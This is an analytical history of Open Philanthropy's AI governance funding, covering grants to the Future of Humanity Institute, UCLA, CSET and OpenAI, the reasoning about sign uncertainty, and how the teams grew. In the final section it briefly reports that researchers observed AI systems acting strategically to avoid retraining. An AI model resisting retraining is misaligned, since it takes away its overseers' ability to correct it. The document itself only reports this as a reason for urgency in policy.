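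In *Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe listed more than ten research outputs from the program that year, including a study of China's AI strategy by Jeffrey Ding and a report on malicious uses of AI by Brundage and others. The malicious uses report was covered by more than 50 news outlets and filled a gap that GiveWell had pointed out in 2015. Brundage held a post at the Strategic AI Research Centre, and he had helped organise a workshop on "bad actors and AI" in February 2017, before the Yale gifts.

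The institute received a much larger award in July 2018. Dafoe's figure of £13.3 million was a maximum. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the award could reach £13,428,434 over three years, with part of it conditional on successful hiring. By the last update in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, roughly two-thirds of the maximum, which was about $17.8 million at the exchange rate of Dafoe's 2018 grant.

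Governance was only one purpose of the award. Its largest parts were for an education and training program under Cotton-Barratt and for keeping and hiring researchers in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its earlier support for the institute had helped fund part of the governance program. This is the best evidence that the general support was used for governance work, although Beckstead's original case had not mentioned such a program.

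The program became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, when it had five full-time researchers. It left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It now has offices in Washington and London, and more than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Dafoe went on to direct work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but its policy work, which Open Philanthropy had listed among the institute's weaknesses, continued at the Centre.

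### Smaller grants for policy research

Open Philanthropy also looked for policy researchers elsewhere. In May 2016, the month of Karnofsky's two essays, its staff asked Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, how a funder could support work on AI policy and strategy. Coefficient Giving describes the conversation as part of an early investigation. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave EFF $199,000 for Eckersley to lead what *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) calls "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions".

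Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, received $277,435 over three years, including a small addition in 2017. He planned to study a future in which AI grows out of many separate software tools and no single company or state controls it. Open Philanthropy did not think this was necessarily the most likely future, but it wanted more scenarios studied carefully and believed Hanson would turn to other research without the money. Its main worry was that the scenario might later look very unlikely in a way it could have foreseen. The worry was reasonable, since AI has advanced mainly through large models that learn from data, not through an accumulation of separate tools. Hanson's project was more about what the world would be like than about what governments should do, which shows how broad "AI strategy" was at the time.

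Open Philanthropy made a much smaller grant of $32,000 to AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) describes the grant as support for work on strategic questions about AI risk. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces grant records, lists a renewal of $100,000 over two years.

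The law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received $1,536,222 in May 2017, by far the largest of these grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years, who would publish papers and hold workshops on governance and policy. The grant was twice as large as Dafoe's two named grants combined, though Parson and Re did not work within a dedicated AI institute.

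Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, came closest to trying to influence policymakers directly. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $260,000 so that he could finish a manuscript on risks from advanced technology, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Danzig produced *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risks of losing control of such technology. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 to spread the report's ideas among US officials and national security leaders abroad. Because Danzig's work also covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, Open Philanthropy classed both grants under global catastrophic risks in general, so a count of grants in its AI focus area would leave them out.

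### How much of the money went to governance

In his annual review for 2016, Karnofsky listed $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and $500,000 for MIRI, as well as the money for the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he reported about $40 million for AI in 2017. OpenAI received $30 million of that, and three technical grants, to MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford, totaled another $6.5 million. The UCLA and Yale grants made up roughly half of the remaining $3.5 million.

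| Use of AI grants, in millions of dollars (approximate) | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research and MIRI | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, general support | 2.0 | counted in 2016 |
| OpenAI | none | 30.0 |
| Policy and strategy research | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Other | close to none | 1.7 |
| Total | 11 | 40 |

In the table, policy and strategy research covers the 2016 Hanson, Electronic Frontier Foundation and AI Impacts grants and the 2017 UCLA and Yale grants. These made up a little under 5% of the total in each year. Adding all the general support for the Future of Humanity Institute raises the 2016 share to about 23%, but that is certainly too high because the institute also worked on technical safety, biotechnology and philosophy.

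Policy research's small share of spending fits Karnofsky's greater confidence in technical research. Few organisations worked on the policy problems of transformative AI, so giving to existing organisations favoured technical work even if Open Philanthropy considered both equally important. Policy research also costs less than starting a computer science research centre, so its share of spending is a poor measure of how much attention it received.

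How much Open Philanthropy spent on AI governance in 2017 depends almost entirely on how much of its $30 million grant to OpenAI is counted. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy later guessed that between 35% and 90% of that grant had effectively supported governance. Even 35% would be $10.5 million, nearly six times the UCLA and Yale grants combined.

### The OpenAI grant

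In March 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit and worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal to give $10 million a year for three years in general support. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended less on how OpenAI would use the money than on the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues".

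Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for intensive analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also thought that a leading lab could make safety research more respectable and would help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. Influencing how such a lab makes decisions counts as governance in the broad sense, but it is very different from paying a political scientist to study the subject, since most of OpenAI's staff would go on building AI.

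The size of the grant followed from Karnofsky's forecast. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, so a close relationship with OpenAI that would help it react to events seemed more useful than any single line of research. Finally, OpenAI had other large donors and would not come to depend on Open Philanthropy.

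When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI but expected that some might come up, and it presented their different starting assumptions as a reason to work together. This is a fair argument for talking to OpenAI but a weaker one for funding it, because a single board member has limited means of settling a serious disagreement.

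The grant also involved unusually close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei, by then a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleague Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two labs that best fitted its plans. In 2016, grants needed approval from both Karnofsky and Tuna. If the same rule applied to this one, Karnofsky approved $30 million for his housemates' employer, where he also took a board seat. The judgement about OpenAI's importance turned out to be right, and outsiders might well have agreed with it in 2017. But disclosure only warned readers about the conflict of interest, and an assessment by people with no connection to OpenAI would have done more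 to reduce it.

Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noting that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. He reasoned that a lab giving away a board seat so cheaply must be getting something else in return, and suggested that this was Open Philanthropy's public endorsement. He worried that a donor a year later would see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and the other safety groups, and conclude that everyone who cared about AI risk approved of OpenAI.

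Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted, so it hardly needed the endorsement. They suggested that it might have valued Karnofsky's advice, which Hoffman conceded was probably part of the explanation. Another commenter noted that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million could have been a larger share of the cash it had. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because the grant would then substantially expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger. His argument about the price is speculative, but his point about expansion is difficult to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's case for the grant relied on gaining influence over OpenAI. If it gained little, the grant mainly gave money and credibility to a company that was speeding up AI progress.

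It is hard to establish whether Karnofsky's seat changed much. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an anonymous commenter recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not as something he had to sell. The commenter added that it was generally difficult to show what a board would have done without a particular member. That is true, but it means there is little public evidence of the benefit that was supposed to justify Open Philanthropy's largest early AI grant. Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

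## How governance became a program of its own

Open Philanthropy appears never to have announced the start of an AI governance program. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* listed AI as a single cause, and so did Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* four years later. The program developed in stages. By 2017 the staff distinguished governance from technical safety. In January 2019 they made a governance grant larger than any earlier AI grant, and in December 2020 they published priorities for the area. By May 2023 governance had a named program with its own program officer.

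### Dewey's two kinds of risk

Daniel Dewey, then the program officer for AI, separated misalignment risks from strategic risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk to effective altruists. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful groups respond to the prospect of transformative AI. These groups might race to build it, attack a rival before the rival gets it, or use it in ways that benefit few people.

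In 2016, Karnofsky had divided the dangers by kind of harm, into misuse and accidents, whereas Dewey was asking what causes the harm. A race between two companies is a strategic risk even if it ends in an accident, because developers who are racing spend less time and money on safety. This extended governance beyond misuse, since even if researchers worked out how to build a safe system, a company could still skip the precautions to finish first.

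Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". For alignment, machine learning departments already had people with most of the necessary skills, and a funder could pay for professors, students and workshops. Strategy required some knowledge of international politics, technology policy, history and machine learning, and he knew of no academic field that combined them. He described the grants so far as scattered and experimental. He wanted people to work on the subject full time so that nobody would have to invent a strategy in a last-minute panic.

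An audience member asked whether the OpenAI grant was a bet on open research. Dewey said it was not, and that the right amount of openness depended on which danger was greater. Labs should share their work widely if a small group might gain too much power, but keep it secret if a single hostile group could cause immense harm. Even a funder who knew how to make labs more open would therefore not know whether to do it, which is a good reason to fund research before giving advice. Dewey's way of checking progress was weaker. He proposed to measure how the field grew, since the final results would come too late to learn from, but a field can grow for years without answering its main questions.

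### The Georgetown grant

Open Philanthropy made a much bigger commitment to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the university received $55 million over five years to start it. The grant is dated January 2019, though Karnofsky counted it among the recommendations for 2018.

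Open Philanthropy had previously made seven grants that it later classed as more than 90% for governance. Six of them totalled about $3.2 million, and the seventh went to the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. CSET would receive an average of $11 million a year, more than three times those six grants combined. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving up to then at just over $110 million, so CSET accounted for about half.

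CSET's job was to advise policymakers on technology and security, beginning with AI, and to train people for government posts. Luke Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. He told Inside Philanthropy that the staff had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI policy. The idea for CSET came from its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. The staff thought his combination of national security credentials, concern about technological risk and interest in doing good cost-effectively was unique. He had hired a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former military appeals judge and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. CSET came much closer than the Future of Humanity Institute to the expert policy institution that Karnofsky had hoped to fund.

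The staff based much of the case on Richard Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*. Danzig argued that national security officials pursue technological superiority as if it were the same as security. Superiority does not prevent accidents, and pursuing it can have unintended effects, such as an arms race or a first strike by a country that fears losing its weapons. Officials who understood this might handle advanced AI more carefully. Open Philanthropy had funded the report, so it was not independent support for the grant, but Danzig, a former Navy secretary, was well placed to know how such officials think.

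CSET could also have encouraged the attitude that Danzig criticised. It planned to track technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, and officials who want superiority can use that information to pursue it. Open Philanthropy's staff were more worried that CSET would draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, though they believed its leaders shared their caution. They also wrote that perhaps nobody yet understood advanced AI well enough to give useful advice, and that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

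Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. CSET expected the August grant to keep it going through 2025. The renewals are evidence that the funder was satisfied, but they are weak evidence of whether CSET's advice made anyone safer.

### The priorities of December 2020

Muehlhauser explained the purpose of this grantmaking in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a December 2020 post for Open Philanthropy. He defined AI governance to include the policies of companies as well as governments, and to cover both research into good governance and "practice and influence", meaning efforts to get good ideas adopted. He narrowed the scope to work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI. Grantees did not need to care about transformative AI, and the AI did not need to be very capable. For example,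 fairly limited software could cause a nuclear war if the US and Russia automated key parts of their nuclear command systems.

Muehlhauser described the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 to show how much governance can achieve. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that included the physicist Ash Carter. Carter and his co-authors wrote a report on the danger, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Carter helped draft the resulting law, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

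In a footnote, Muehlhauser limited the comparison to the claim that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk from technology. He did not mean that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI was urgent. The example supports his claim, but there are two reasons to be careful about applying it to grants. First, the foundations may deserve less credit than the story suggests. Another footnote quotes Carter's account, in which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them. Second, everyone in the room had the clear goal of keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists and hostile states, and Muehlhauser did not think AI governance had many goals as clear as that.

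He listed four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy tended to fund:

- research on how AI may develop and which goals are worth pursuing, such as GovAI's
- research and advocacy for goals the staff had already come to favour, such as better methods for making sure that an advanced AI system will work as intended
- scholarships, career advice and other support for people entering the field
- advice and training for governments and companies, such as the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff.

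The post also has a table of 37 grants made at least partly for the sake of governance, with Muehlhauser's guess at how much of each went to governance work. The grants break down by year as follows:

| Year | Over 90% governance | 35% to 90% | Under 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
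| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 |

In 2020 Open Philanthropy made 14 of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for governance. This is good evidence that governance had become a regular activity. It does not show when the money arrived, because CSET's $55 million and the $260,000 for Danzig each count as one grant. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending depended heavily on how much time the staff had and which opportunities they found, so the jump in 2020 may partly reflect staff having more time to look for grants.

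### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser favoured research because of what he called sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He had encountered this problem more often in governance than in grants for technical alignment research.

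In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same chance of success but a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one for every $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is half that of the first. A funder that wanted at least one unit for every $40,000 would reject it. Hits-based giving can therefore accept many failures, as long as few of them are harmful.

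The same numbers are a reason to do research before advocacy. If a study could show in advance whether the second grant would do harm, the funder could cancel the grant in those cases. That would bring the expected value back up to 40 units, compared with 20 for starting advocacy immediately.

A funder could use this argument to keep studying forever, since someone can nearly always imagine how a policy might backfire. But such research only helps if somebody acts on it, and the chance to act may not last. If there is a 50% chance that the opportunity will be gone before the study ends, waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 units, the same as acting now. A real study would also cost money and leave some doubt, so even a smaller chance of missing the opportunity could make it better to act now.

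Muehlhauser did not say how the staff would decide that they had studied enough. He had no concrete list of goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing. But he was already funding some advocacy and a good deal of direct advice to governments, so the objection is stronger against his reasoning than against his grants. Research and training can also do harm, for example if the people they help go on to promote bad policies. Muehlhauser acknowledged that there was usually some uncertainty about whether even the work he admired would do more good than harm.

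Open Philanthropy waited too long to work on another cause, lead poisoning. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, recalled that the staff had considered working on it since 2019 and had a commissioned report in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start in earnest. Each decision to gather more information had seemed reasonable. This happened even though no one there doubted that reducing lead poisoning would be good. The staff often had such doubts about work in AI governance, so it would be even easier to keep putting that work off.

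In AI, the early research and training seem to have been useful once politicians became interested. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a major political subject, and Berger thought fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help without Open Philanthropy's earlier work. He was judging his own organisation, but it would have been hard to start a centre like CSET and train its staff in a few months.

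Later events also supported Muehlhauser's worry about harm. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the first version of a California AI safety bill seemed to have mobilised some influential opponents of regulation. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps", though he could not tell how much of the opposition would have appeared anyway.

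### A team, and then two

Open Philanthropy had hired Muehlhauser in 2015 as a research analyst, and he worked on subjects as different as forecasting and animal consciousness. He was a senior research analyst at the time of the Georgetown grant. In a May 2023 newsletter, Open Philanthropy called him its program officer for AI Governance and Policy, though the program may well have had that name earlier. Open Philanthropy also announced in the newsletter that he had published 12 tentative policy ideas for reducing existential risk from AI, so by then he had a list of goals.

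That autumn Open Philanthropy (2023) was hiring for five teams that worked on catastrophic risks. Governance and technical safety had separate teams, though both remained within a single AI focus area. According to the job descriptions, the governance program aimed to give away more than $100 million a year. The head of technical safety grantmaking estimated in a hiring post that her team had recommended about $25 million in grants the year before. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a target and the other estimates past grants. Still, governance was probably the larger program by 2023, whereas explicit policy research had received less than 5% of the AI money in 2017.

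The jobs had changed as well. Open Philanthropy wanted someone in Washington to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year toward US policy advocacy, which might include working with lobbyists and running media campaigns. It told applicants in the job description, "This is not an academic position." Another new grantmaker would fund technical tools for governance, such as security features on AI chips that would let regulators check how companies use them.

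Berger reported that grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them had only doubled. The organisation was therefore short of people when interest in AI policy surged. Journalists and others also began to ask whether it had too much influence on the debate. Berger welcomed the questions and replied that his grantees disagreed deeply about how likely the risks were and what to do about them. This only partly answers the concern, because grantees who disagree may still depend on the same funder.

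In July 2026 the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, divided the team's work. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over US AI policy. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works to speed up science and industry and had early support from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy. That team could still make some US grants, but the plan was for Watney to take on all of them eventually.

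Watney also oversees government relations and a fund for economic growth. His experience outside AI safety may help him with officials who distrust safety advocates, but growth and safety can conflict when a precaution slows development. Muehlhauser still had a lot of money to direct. In its September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reported that he and a colleague had recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, about twice as much per year as CSET initially received.

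### What changed about regulation

The staff still shared Karnofsky's 2016 worry about premature regulation when they funded CSET in 2019, and in 2020 Muehlhauser did not know whether tighter rules would help. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen were writing that governments had "a crucial role to play" and should already be using many of the policy tools available to them. The work they found valuable included proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety and security practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress.

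Berger and Oehlsen had changed their minds more about timing than about what good regulation looks like. Like Karnofsky, they were sceptical of rules that did not address the worst dangers. They gave three reasons for thinking those dangers had become more pressing: AI had advanced quickly, the heads of leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, and researchers had observed AI systems acting strategically to avoid retraining.

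These are good reasons to think the problem is urgent, but they do not show that regulation will help. Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's question about whether Western rules would give less careful states an advantage, but did not directly answer it. They also thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, which makes the question harder to avoid. The proposals they favoured suggest a partial answer, since rules that apply only to large developers leave most of the industry alone, but democracies depend on those same developers to stay ahead.
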